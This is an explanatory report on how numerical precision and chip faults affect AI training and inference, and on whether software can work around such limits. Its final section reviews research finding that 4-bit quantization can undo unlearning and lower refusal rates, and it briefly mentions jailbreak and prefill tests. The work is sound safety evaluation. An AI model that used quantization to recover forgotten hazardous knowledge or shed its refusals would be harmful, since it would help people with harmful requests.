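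Tiny numerical differences can do lasting harm in reinforcement learning. One program, built for speed, generates answers from the model, and another computes the gradients from those answers. Both use the same weights, but they may add numbers in a different order or, as *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) points out, round them at different places in the calculation. They therefore assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, so the model is trained on answers generated by what is in effect a slightly different model.

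These differences multiply over a long answer. If the training program's probability is 0.1% higher at each of 5,000 tokens, its probability for the whole answer is about 148 times as high (1.001⁵⁰⁰⁰). If the errors vary in direction, they mostly cancel, and the typical difference is about 7% (√5,000 × 0.1%). In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny difference can also send a token to another expert, according to *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

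*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the clearest test of how this mismatch affects training. The researchers built VeXact, a program for generating answers whose probabilities match the training program's to the last bit. They trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model once with an ordinary generating program and once with VeXact. With the ordinary program, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose to 0.293 and then fell to 0.067. With VeXact, it kept improving and reached 0.534. In a smaller model, early updates moved 17.3% of token probabilities in the wrong direction with the ordinary program and none with VeXact.

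Qi and colleagues found a simpler remedy in switching from BF16 to FP16, whose steps are eight times finer, which made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller. They trained a model on 1,460 problems it could already solve some of the time. A standard training method peaked at 73% or 84% in BF16, depending on the software, and then collapsed, while training in FP16 reached about 99%. BF16's wide range helps in pretraining, but by this later stage the model's numbers have settled into a range that FP16 mostly covers, and precision matters more.

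Rounding may not be the whole explanation. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch grows during training and proposes adjusting the learning rate to control it. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the numerical part of the mismatch as roughly constant, but adds that the generating program may also use slightly older weights. The VeXact experiment shows that removing the numerical part can prevent a collapse, but it doesn't settle whether that part grows.

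Agreement between the two programs matters most. VeXact prevented the collapse by matching the training program's arithmetic exactly, without using higher-precision numbers. Low-precision weights don't have to cause a mismatch if both programs round them the same way, as DeepSeek's do with its 4-bit expert weights.

### Anthropic's missing tokens

Mismatches in numerical precision can also degrade a finished model's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made its Claude models worse in August and September 2025. Only one involved numerical precision. Of the other two, one sent requests to the wrong servers and the other made some models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

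Claude picks each token from a list of the most probable candidates. On Google's TPU chips, the software computed the probabilities in BF16, but the compiler, which translates the program for the chip, converted some operations to FP32 to save time. Suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.3010, which BF16 rounds to about 0.3008. If one operation finds a maximum of 0.3010 in FP32 and another keeps only tokens whose BF16 probability is at least that high, the token is dropped. A mismatch like this occasionally removed the most probable token from Claude's list.

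Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code to fix the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a worse bug. A fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The errors changed when engineers switched on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed that the bug had affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it had affected two other models. It then switched to an exact method and moved some operations to FP32, which made the models slightly slower.

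The rounding error here was less than a tenth of a percent, far smaller than the errors in a 4-bit model. It did harm because a yes-or-no decision depended on it, and averaging could not reduce the effect. A model's tolerance for errors can also make a fault harder to find. Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

### How unreliable chips would have to be

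Models tolerate errors that are small, vary in direction and occur early enough for later steps to correct them. They have much more trouble with errors that produce an enormous value, consistently push results in one direction, or are small but change a decision. Making chips randomly less reliable would produce a mixture of all these errors. It would be a poor way to limit capability, because training would tolerate most of them, and many of the rest would cause visible failures that developers could undo by going back to a saved copy of the model.

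The main harm would then be lost time. Suppose each serious fault sets a training run back one hour. At the rate Meta reported for Llama 3, one fault every nine days, the run would lose about 0.5% of its time. With a hundred times as many faults, it would lose almost half. A run on ten times as many chips would lose that much if each chip were only ten times less reliable, unless its developers found faster ways to recover. Serious faults that nobody notices are more worrying, because developers could deploy a model damaged near the end of training if their tests missed the damage.

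## Whether software can make up for imprecise or faulty hardware

A limit on the precision or reliability of chips would hold AI back only if developers couldn't work around it in software. They can combine low-precision operations to get high-precision results, and they can repeat work on faulty chips and keep the answer that most runs produce. Both methods require extra computation, and both fail under certain conditions.

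### Precise results from coarse arithmetic

The basic method is long multiplication. Suppose a machine can multiply only two-digit numbers and has to find 1,234 × 5,678. If it splits the numbers into 12 and 34 and into 56 and 78, four small products give the exact answer:

12 × 56 × 10,000 + (12 × 78 + 34 × 56) × 100 + 34 × 78 = 7,006,652

Leaving out the last product would save a quarter of the multiplications and change the answer by only 0.04%.

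The Ozaki scheme does this with whole matrices. It lets chips built for AI produce the 64-bit results (FP64) that many scientific simulations need. An FP64 number has 53 significant bits and an 8-bit integer holds 7 plus a sign, so the software splits each matrix into 8 slices of 8-bit integers. Multiplying every slice of one matrix by every slice of the other takes up to 64 low-precision matrix multiplications, though the software can skip those too small to affect the result. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) explains that the chip adds up the products of the 8-bit integers in 32-bit integers. No product exceeds 128 × 128 = 16,384, so a 32-bit integer can hold the sum of 130,000 products without rounding.

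A newer version, Ozaki-II, needs fewer multiplications because it works with remainders. To multiply 23 by 37, for example, it can divide both by 9, 10 and 11, which leaves remainders of 5, 3 and 1 for 23 and 1, 7 and 4 for 37. Multiplying the matching remainders gives 5, 21 and 4, and 21 divided by 10 leaves 1. The only whole number below 9 × 10 × 11 = 990 that leaves remainders of 5, 1 and 4 is 851, the correct product. For FP64 results, 15 or 16 divisors are enough, so about 16 multiplications replace up to 64.

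*FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya et al., 2026) measures the speed of Ozaki-II on three recent chips. The table shows trillions of 64-bit operations per second for 16,384-by-16,384 matrices.

| Chip | Built-in FP64 circuits | Emulated with 8-bit integers | Emulated with FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | 69.1 | 123.9 | not reported |
| NVIDIA B200 | 35.9 | 131.1 | 63.7 |
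| NVIDIA GB300 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 63.8 |

Emulation was faster than the built-in FP64 circuits on all three chips, most of all on the GB300, which has very little FP64 capacity left. But with matrices of 1,024 rows and columns, it was three to six times slower on the MI355X and the B200. Emulation also uses a lot of low-precision computing. The B200 can do up to 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and each emulated 64-bit operation took about as long as 34 of those. The multiplications account for 16, and the rest is due to splitting and reassembling the numbers, moving data and running below peak speed. Multiplying the largest matrices took about 120 gigabytes of memory with emulation, instead of 37.5.

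Emulation also lost accuracy in one test. The team multiplied the columns of one matrix by various powers of two and divided the matching rows of the other by the same powers, which leaves the exact product unchanged. The scaling did not change the ordinary FP64 result, but the emulated result became less accurate as the range of powers widened. The cause resembles the outlier problem in block scaling, except that here a whole row shares one scale.

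Świrydowicz and colleagues at AMD, which plans to sell a chip with strong FP64 circuits, conclude that emulation suits less than 10% of scientific computing. Their main reason is that most scientific programs do little large-scale matrix multiplication. That objection applies less to AI, where most of the computation is matrix multiplication.

Programmers have also adapted when chip makers changed the low-precision circuits. The GPU versions of the scheme began with 16-bit slices and moved to 8-bit integers, according to *Analysis of Floating-Point Matrix Multiplication Computed via Integer Arithmetic* (2025). NVIDIA then reduced integer speed on its newest chips, and *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino and Ozaki, 2026) modified Ozaki-II to use FP8. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) extends the approach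 to FP4.

AI developers rarely need 64 bits, but the same method could run a model's sensitive 16-bit layers on a chip that multiplied only in 4 bits. FP4 includes nine evenly spaced values, from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, so an FP4 number can serve as a digit in base 9. Three such digits can represent every whole number from −364 to 364, which covers the −255 to 255 needed for BF16's 8 significant bits. Each 16-bit multiplication becomes 3 × 3 = 9 FP4 multiplications. Since FP4 multiplications run four to six times as fast as 16-bit ones on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the emulated layers would take roughly 1.5 to 2.3 times as long, before overheads. This assumes that the chip can still add in high precision.

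### Four-bit savings on older chips

Software can also imitate a format coarser than any the chip supports. NVIDIA's Hopper chips, the generation before Blackwell, have no FP4 circuits. In *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (March 2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues reported a way to get some of the benefits of FP4 on these chips. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters on 256 Hopper GPUs. Their software stored many activations in MXFP4 and sent them between chips in that format, then converted them to FP8 for multiplication.

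An activation takes about 1.03 bytes in FP8 and 0.53 bytes in MXFP4, including its share of the scale. The change cut peak memory use from 74.2% to 59.4% of each chip's 80 gigabytes.

This alone didn't make training faster. The speedup came from using the freed memory to keep activations that the FP8 version had to discard and recompute. Training then processed 1,302 tokens per second on each chip, 12.5% more than the best FP8 setup that fit in memory. On a model with 236 billion parameters, where memory was less tight, the 4-bit version was 1 to 7% slower than FP8 at the same settings because of the conversions.

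The method also reduced quality somewhat. In a 16-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens, the loss was 0.61% higher than with BF16, compared with 0.29% higher for FP8. Hopper GPUs still multiply at FP8 speed, so the method provides FP4's savings in memory and communication but not its faster arithmetic.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The mathematics of correcting random errors goes back to von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956). He considered circuits in which every logic gate has a fixed probability of giving a wrong output, and showed that enough redundancy can make the whole circuit reliable if that probability is below a threshold.

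A simple case shows where the threshold comes from. Three copies of a circuit each give a wrong signal with probability η, and a gate that is itself wrong with probability ε takes the majority. If the errors are independent, then

error after the vote = ε + (1 − 2ε) × (3η² − 2η³)

If the voting gates fail 1% of the time and the signals start with a 5% error rate, one round of voting reduces the error rate to 1.7%, a second reduces it to 1.1%, and it settles just above 1%. If the gates fail 20% of the time, the error rate rises from 5% to 20%, then to 26%, and eventually to 50%, which is no better than a coin toss. The threshold between these outcomes in this scheme is a gate failure rate of one in six. It is lower in a circuit whose gates must also compute between votes.

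Voting can't push the error rate of a single signal below that of the voting gate. Von Neumann therefore carried each signal on a bundle of wires and took the majority value as the signal's value. If each wire in a bundle of 100 independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that most of them are wrong is negligible. This takes a great deal of extra hardware. Gács (1986) adds that stored information also decays, so such a machine has to keep repairing its memory even when it isn't using it.

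Today's chips are nowhere near the threshold, judging by how rarely Meta noticed silent faults while training Llama 3.

### The arithmetic of voting

When errors are rare, repeating each step of a task a few times and taking the majority result makes them much rarer. Suppose each run of a step fails independently with probability p = 0.001, and a single wrong step ruins the task. With three runs of each step, the majority is wrong only if at least two fail, and the probability of that is about 3p², or 3 in a million. With five runs, at least three must fail, and the probability is about 10p³, or 1 in 100 million.

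| Runs of each step | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 5% |
| 5 | 99.999% | 99% |

This calculation counts a step as failed if most runs are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers. It applies equally to errors by a chip or an AI model, but these have different remedies.

When a chip is faulty, running the same calculation on a healthy one gives the right result. A developer can detect most faults with two runs instead of three, and needs to repeat only the pieces where the two results differ.

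A model can make mistakes even when the chips compute everything correctly, and better chips wouldn't remove these mistakes. Repeating the calculation exactly reproduces the mistake. Taking a majority vote over several answers helps only if the model answers with some randomness or receives the question in different forms, and if it is right more often than not.

### Whether errors must compound in long tasks

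Some critics think that AI models can't do long tasks because their mistakes add up. A well-known version comes from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argued in 2023 that models which write one token after another are "doomed". Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that the simple form of this argument assumes independent errors and no self-correction, like the earlier formula for plans of many steps. Solving that formula for the longest task a model can finish with probability s gives

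number of steps = ln(s) / ln(1 − p)

By this formula, a task with a 1% error rate per step has an even chance of success at 69 steps, and one with a 0.1% error rate has the same chance at 693. This is also a reason for optimism, because a small improvement in accuracy per step makes much longer tasks possible.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a constant failure rate roughly fits data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task, in human working time, AI agents can complete. Under this model each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks, and would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 52 seconds.

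Ord suggested that long tasks have many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. His model predicts that the task length for 80% success is about a third of the length for 50% success, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's study, found that it was a quarter to a sixth of that length.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve in which the failure rate falls as a task continues. With the typical value Hamilton found, the agent in the example would complete about 20% of four-hour tasks instead of 6%, but would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 3 seconds. Another curve, which fits slightly better, gives a task length for 99% success that is 20 times longer, so nobody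 really knows how reliable agents are on short tasks.

The failure rate may not actually fall within a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even when the failure rate within each task is constant or rising. Repeated runs of the same task can help tell these cases apart, and Zhao found no good evidence in METR's data that failure rates fall within a task. For the five strongest models in an earlier data release, the evidence pointed towards a rise, but only under assumptions that the data can't confirm.

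Sinha and colleagues tested the assumptions more directly. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning and almost no knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best model in the main test, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, got through 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of the tasks.

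The error rate per turn also rose over time. To find out why, the team replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers there were in a model's history, the more mistakes it made at turn 100, and larger models had the same weakness. A chip fault that corrupted an early answer could presumably also cause later mistakes, even after the fault had ended.

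Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering were not affected by earlier errors, even when every previous answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do much more in one turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while the best models without reasoning could add no more than about six. Errors therefore don't have to compound at a fixed rate, because the rate depends on how a model handles its own earlier answers.

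### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting to complete a very long task. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading reasoning models had failed at the puzzle with more than five or six disks when they had to write out the whole solution.

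The team's system, MAKER, made a separate request to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for every move. Each request contained only the general strategy, the last move and the current position of the disks, so old mistakes couldn't build up in the text. MAKER sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is wrong with probability p, and all the wrong answers are the same, then

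probability that the right answer wins = 1 / [1 + (p / (1 − p))^k]

With p = 0.001 and a required lead of three votes, MAKER chooses a wrong answer about once in a billion steps. A simple majority vote among three answers would fail 3,000 times as often. MAKER still uses barely more than three answers per step on average, because it generates more only when the first ones disagree. A required lead of four would allow about a thousand times as many steps at the same risk.

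MAKER made all the moves correctly. Most steps needed only three valid answers, but one took 18 rounds of voting. Before counting votes, the software threw out answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding suspicious answers also meant that the first two votes on a step were less often both wrong.

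Dividing the work so finely was essential. If one request covers many moves, two answers agree only when every move matches, so the computation needed for voting rises exponentially with the number of moves. This may explain why Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only slightly when models did many additions in one turn. If a model makes an error in 1% of steps and a request covers 1,000 of them, only about 1 answer in 23,000 is right, so voting rarely has a correct answer to select.

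The puzzle also suits this method unusually well. Every step had one right answer, and a short computer program could have solved the whole thing. MAKER shows that a model can carry out a very long plan despite regular mistakes, but the team supplied that plan.

### When redundancy fails

Errors that affect every copy are the most serious problem. Suppose 1% of the errors in the voting example affect all the copies at once. The shared error rate is then 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per step, which leaves a 0.005% chance of completing a million steps correctly, however many copies vote. For a 99% chance, no more than about one error in 100,000 could be shared.

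Using different chips removes errors caused by one defective chip, but not those caused by a design flaw the chips share or a bug in the software they all use. Copies of a model share far more errors because they have the same weights. An analysis that Zhao cites found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data ended the same way every time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. If a model gives the same wrong answer at a particular step 60% of the time and the right answer otherwise, MAKER's rule picks the wrong answer 77% of the time.

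Some steps are also hard to check. Two good research plans may have nothing in common, so software can't count identical answers, and a second model judging them may miss the same errors as the first. Even on a simple step, agreement only makes the answer likely to be right. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) therefore distinguishes MAKER's voting from checks that can establish that an answer is correct. Chip faults are easier to check for, because each calculation has only one correct result if the software fixes the order of addition. Ozaki-II makes this simpler still. In Świrydowicz and colleagues' tests, it gave identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips, unlike ordinary FP64.

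The voter can fail too. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of picking the wrong answer at each step, a million-step task has only a 37% chance of success, even if all the voter's inputs are correct. But comparing answers takes far less computing than producing them, so a developer can run the comparison several times or on a more reliable chip.

The remaining obstacle is the extra computing required. Running everything five times takes five times the computing, but checking for chip faults can take much less. The protections that Xia and colleagues tested lengthened training by less than 7%.

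### A barrier or a tax

These figures suggest that a limit on precision or reliability would increase the computing AI needs but wouldn't cap what it can do. If a chip could multiply only in FP4, a model trained with NVIDIA's recipe, which keeps 16% of the linear layers in BF16, would need to emulate BF16 for those layers. If FP4 is five times as fast as BF16, emulation would make the multiplication take about 40% longer. If overheads doubled the emulation time, as they roughly did in the 64-bit tests, the multiplication would take 2.3 times as long as it did originally. Running everything twice to catch chip faults would bring the total to between about three and five times the original computing.

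For a large developer, that would be like losing two thirds to four fifths of its chips. It could wait longer, train a smaller model or, unless governments also limited total computing, buy more chips. Someone with a single computer might have to give up.

Chips would have to be extraordinarily unreliable before the extra computation needed to correct their errors became a barrier. Suppose a chip made one arithmetic error per second on average. A day's work would contain about 86,400 errors, but if software divided the work into pieces of a hundredth of a second, about 99% of the pieces would be correct. Running each piece on two chips and repeating the 2% or so that disagreed would take only slightly more than twice as much computation. This works only if the errors are limited to arithmetic. If they also affected the instructions that control the chip, it would crash constantly and be useless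 for any work, including AI.

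## Whether safety training survives reduced precision

Careful rounding can keep a model capable at low precision, so it matters whether the model also stays safe. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests and sometimes to forget particular texts or facts (unlearning). Low precision would act as a safeguard if coarse rounding weakened dangerous abilities before these safe behaviours. If the safe behaviours weakened first, the rounded model could still do harm and would be more willing to help with it. Only studies that measure both capability and safety on the same rounded model can show which happens.

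### Changes smaller than a rounding step

Reduced precision could plausibly remove safe behaviours first, because developers add them late in training, often with only slight changes to the weights. Unlearning is the clearest example. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, note that the usual unlearning benchmarks use peak learning rates of 10⁻⁵ or less, at least 30 times lower than the rate Meta used to train Llama-3-8B. Larger changes to the weights would damage the model's other knowledge.

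In the integer rounding that they analyse, the gap between neighbouring values is

step = largest weight in the group / 2^(bits − 1)

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.08. The step is then 0.01 at 4 bits and 0.000625 at 8 bits. Unlearning moves another weight in the group from 0.0320 to 0.0345, a change of a quarter of the 4-bit step.

| Storage | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
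| Unrounded | 0.0320 | 0.0345 |
| 8 bits | 0.031875 | 0.034375 |
| 4 bits | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The change survives in the 8-bit version but not in the 4-bit version. A small change can survive if the weight starts near a midpoint between two grid values. Moving from 0.0345 to 0.0370, for example, would change the rounded weight from 0.03 to 0.04. If weights are spread evenly over the grid, the chance that a small change survives is the change divided by the step, which is 25% here.

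Real changes are far smaller. Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, compared a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model before and after unlearning. The weights had moved by 0.00003 on average, and 83% of them hadn't moved at all. With a step of 0.01, changes of this size would make only about 0.3% of the weights round differently. Mishra and Mehreen used a much coarser grid, with a step of 0.268, and more than 99.9% of the weights rounded to the same value as before. The 4-bit version of the unlearned model is therefore almost identical to the 4-bit version of the original, which still contains the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

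### Forgotten text that comes back

Zhang and colleagues tested this on MUSE, a benchmark that uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. They trained models on the texts, made the models unlearn part of the material, and then rounded their weights. Models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they should have lost when the unlearning method also tried to protect other knowledge. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised that to 83%.

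The next table shows one method's results on the news articles. The method trains the model to predict the unwanted articles badly while still learning from those it should keep. The scores measure overlap with the correct text, up to 100.

| Model | Copying unwanted articles | Answering questions about them | Answering questions about articles to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
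| Original, 4 bits | 34.2 | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Unlearned | 0.0 | 28.9 | 34.2 |
| Unlearned, 8 bits | 0.0 | 26.9 | 33.6 |
| Unlearned, 4 bits | 25.0 | 50.1 | 47.7 |
| Never trained on the unwanted articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |

In this experiment, the safety measure was unlearning, which held at 8 bits, but at 4 bits the model scored almost as if it had never unlearned anything. Its score on the articles it was supposed to retain also rose, from 34.2 to 47.7, because rounding undid the collateral damage along with the forgetting. AWQ and GPTQ, two more careful rounding methods, gave nearly the same results.

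In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) found a similar effect in Llama-3-8B, which they had trained to forget 400 questions and answers about invented authors. Four unlearning methods each reduced the model's accuracy on these questions to below 5%. Simulated 4-bit rounding raised it from 2.8 to 26.2% with one method, from 3.7 to 21.2% with another, from 0.8 to 15.1% with a third, and only from 1.1 to 5.1% with the fourth. Accuracy on the questions the model was meant to remember stayed between 51 and 54%.

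This effect depended on how Khan and Sohel stored the model. The unlearning was contained in a small set of weights added to a base model that was already in 4 bits. When they merged the two and used an ordinary 4-bit format, the forgotten answers didn't return. They also call 8-bit rounding harmless, but their 8-bit test showed zero accuracy even for a method that had left the model answering 64% of the unwanted questions correctly. That test was evidently faulty, so Zhang and colleagues' 8-bit results are better evidence.

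### Attempts to repeat and repair it

Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) had trouble reproducing the effect when they reran the MUSE tests with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*. With the method in the table above, their model stopped copying the Harry Potter novels and didn't resume at 4 bits, whereas the copying score in Zhang and colleagues' version rose from 0 to 17.9. On the news articles, unlearning had barely worked, so rounding had little to restore. Most of the scores for unwanted knowledge fell or stayed about the same at 4 bits, although the paper presents its results as a failure of unlearning under quantization.

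*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) covers 150 unlearned models. After 4-bit rounding, many of them scored lower on two measures of how much text a model reproduces, which suggests that rounding often damaged the remaining memory rather than restoring it. So although forgotten material can return at 4 bits, it doesn't always.

Researchers also disagree about why the unlearned knowledge returns. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* that unlearning succeeds only within a narrow range of weight values, so any small displacement can bring the knowledge back. They report a rise from 13% to about 54% of the original knowledge on the news articles, but this doesn't independently confirm the effect, because their scores for unrepaired models are the same as those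 Zhang and colleagues had published. The simpler explanation also fits better with the improvement in the knowledge the model was meant to keep, because random displacements would more often damage that knowledge than restore it.

Most repairs either make unlearning's changes large enough to survive rounding or train the model to withstand it. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate but updated only the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. Wang and colleagues rounded the most sensitive weights during unlearning, so that the model forgot under the conditions it would later face. On the news articles, the first repair lowered the 4-bit score for unwanted knowledge from 50.1 to 34.6 and the second lowered it to 28.3, compared with 33.1 for a model that never saw those articles. But the score for knowledge the model was meant to keep also fell, from 47.7 to about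 32 or 33, roughly where unlearning had left it before rounding.

Sometimes the side effects were much worse. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests on the Harry Potter novels, the repaired model's truthfulness score fell from 35.1 to 0.2. Khan and Sohel's repair kept accuracy on the unwanted questions below 5% at every precision, but accuracy on the questions the model should still answer fell from about 52% to under 5%. Abitante and colleagues found milder side effects when they concentrated the changes in a small set of extra weights and merged them into the model before rounding. With one method on the novels, this raised the 4-bit score for knowledge the model should keep from 50.2 to 58.1.

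Newer unlearning methods withstand reduced precision better, without such drastic side effects. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised the score for copying news articles only from 1.1 to 5.8 and lowered the score for knowledge of the novels. *KUDA* (2026) tested a method that changes a model's internal representations of hazardous knowledge. Reassuringly, neither 8-bit nor 4-bit rounding brought the knowledge back, even though 4-bit rounding made the models somewhat less useful in general.

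### Refusals after compression

A model that refuses to explain something usually still knows it, so refusal is different from unlearning. Early studies of how reduced precision affects refusals and related behaviour found mixed results. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites 2024 work by Hong and colleagues in which moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness compared with coarser compression. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) used four benchmarks and human checks, and found that the effect of each rounding method depended on the model and that no method was consistently the safest.

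*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of capability and safety. Kadadekar tested 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters, measuring the quality of their ordinary text and how often they refused harmful requests. In nine versions, quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while refusals fell by more than ten percentage points. The table shows eight of these.

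| Model | Rounding method | Change in text quality | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ, 4 bits | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ, 4 bits | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4 bits | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ, 4 bits | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ, 4 bits | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ, 4 bits | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ, 4 bits | −0.3 | −12.3 |
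| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K, about 2 bits | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Even the smallest of these losses could matter a great deal. If rounding lowers the share of harmful requests a model refuses from 95% to 83%, the model answers 17% of them instead of 5%, more than three times as many. The rounded model would do less harm overall only if each answer were less than 30% as useful as before, and 4-bit weights rarely reduce capability nearly that much.

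Bit count alone didn't predict how well a model's refusals survived. Kadadekar also tested formats from llama.cpp, a program many people use to run models at home. No version in the 8-bit, 6-bit or 5-bit formats kept its quality while losing many refusals. In llama.cpp's common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, refusal rates changed by less than 3 points in every model, although one of the six versions failed Kadadekar's overall safety check. The largest change in the 2-bit format was 16 points, compared with 57 for AWQ at 4 bits.

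The evidence that capability survived is weaker than the evidence that safety didn't. Kadadekar measured quality mainly by how closely a model's text resembled reference answers, which could miss losses in hard reasoning. The 8-point improvements for Llama-3.2-1B are also suspicious. AI models graded the refusal results, but a second grader's verdicts matched the first's on 90% of the answers and didn't remove any of the dangerous cases.

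The losses were smaller in the 7-billion-parameter models than in the smallest one. Larger models may lose fewer refusals, just as they lose less reasoning ability, but six models from four families are too few to establish a trend, and today's most capable models are far larger.

Truthfulness seems less fragile than refusals. When Zhang and colleagues rounded four models they had trained to forget the Harry Potter novels to 4 bits, the models started copying the novels again, but their scores on a truthfulness test changed by only −2.4 to +0.2 points. Kadadekar also tested truthfulness and bias. Each was positively related to text quality in some models and negatively in others, so good text quality doesn't guarantee that a model is truthful or unbiased.

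### Why the direction varies

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tried to explain why some rounded models refuse less and others refuse more. Kaya tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters in two situations. In the first, Kaya gave each model a harmful request and the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, then let it continue. This is a good test of how easily refusals fail, because they depend heavily on the first few words of an answer. In the second, the models received jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a refusal, and wrote the whole answer themselves.

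The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0% for the original, as judged by an AI grader. Kaya's reading of a sample of the answers suggested a larger increase of 19 points, with a wide margin of error. Llama-3.2-3B changed in the opposite direction, complying with 34.8% of the jailbreaks at 4 bits, down from 45.0%. But it also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B didn't change significantly in either test.

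Rounding to 8 bits did not significantly change how often any of the three models gave harmful answers. In the first test, it changed the outcome for 3 to 10% of individual requests, but the changes in each direction roughly cancelled out. If a rounded model answers a single request that the original refused, that is therefore weak evidence that rounding has made it less safe.

Kaya then checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Shuffling the rounding errors among neighbouring weights, or replacing them with random noise, produced changes that averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of every rounding error appeared to reverse the effect in both models, and doubling the errors made it larger. So the effect came from the particular pattern of the errors. Each rounding method produces a different pattern, and different implementations of the same method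 can too.

This explains how careful studies can contradict each other. Kadadekar's GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-3B refused harmful requests 21 percentage points less often than the original, while Kaya's GPTQ version of the same model complied with jailbreaks 5 percentage points less often than the original. The two studies used different requests, but they also used different software to make the GPTQ versions.

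Kaya's results also count against a simple version of the argument from small changes, in which rounding merely erases safety training. If that were true, Llama-3.2-3B should have complied with more jailbreaks, but it did not. Erasure explains the return of forgotten text better than it explains changes in refusals. Those changes seem to depend more on whether the rounding errors happen to push the model towards refusing or complying.

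Whether abilities or safe behaviours fail first therefore depends on the model and the method. At 8 bits, neither usually changes much. At 4 bits, most capability survives, so a model becomes riskier if it refuses less or recovers knowledge it was trained to forget. This happens often enough that nobody can rely on low precision as a safeguard. None of the studies of refusals measured whether the same rounded models kept dangerous abilities.

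### Protecting safety and testing the final version

One remedy is to choose the rounding with safety in mind. AWQ and GPTQ usually tune their rounding on general text, which contains few refusals, so the tuning is not aimed at preserving refusals. Adding harmful requests and good refusals to that text might help, as a broader mix did for mathematics in Kim's 2-bit model. Using more bits may not be enough. Kaya tried smaller blocks and a format that kept some layers in 6 bits, but Qwen2.5-3B still continued more harmful answers than the original model did.

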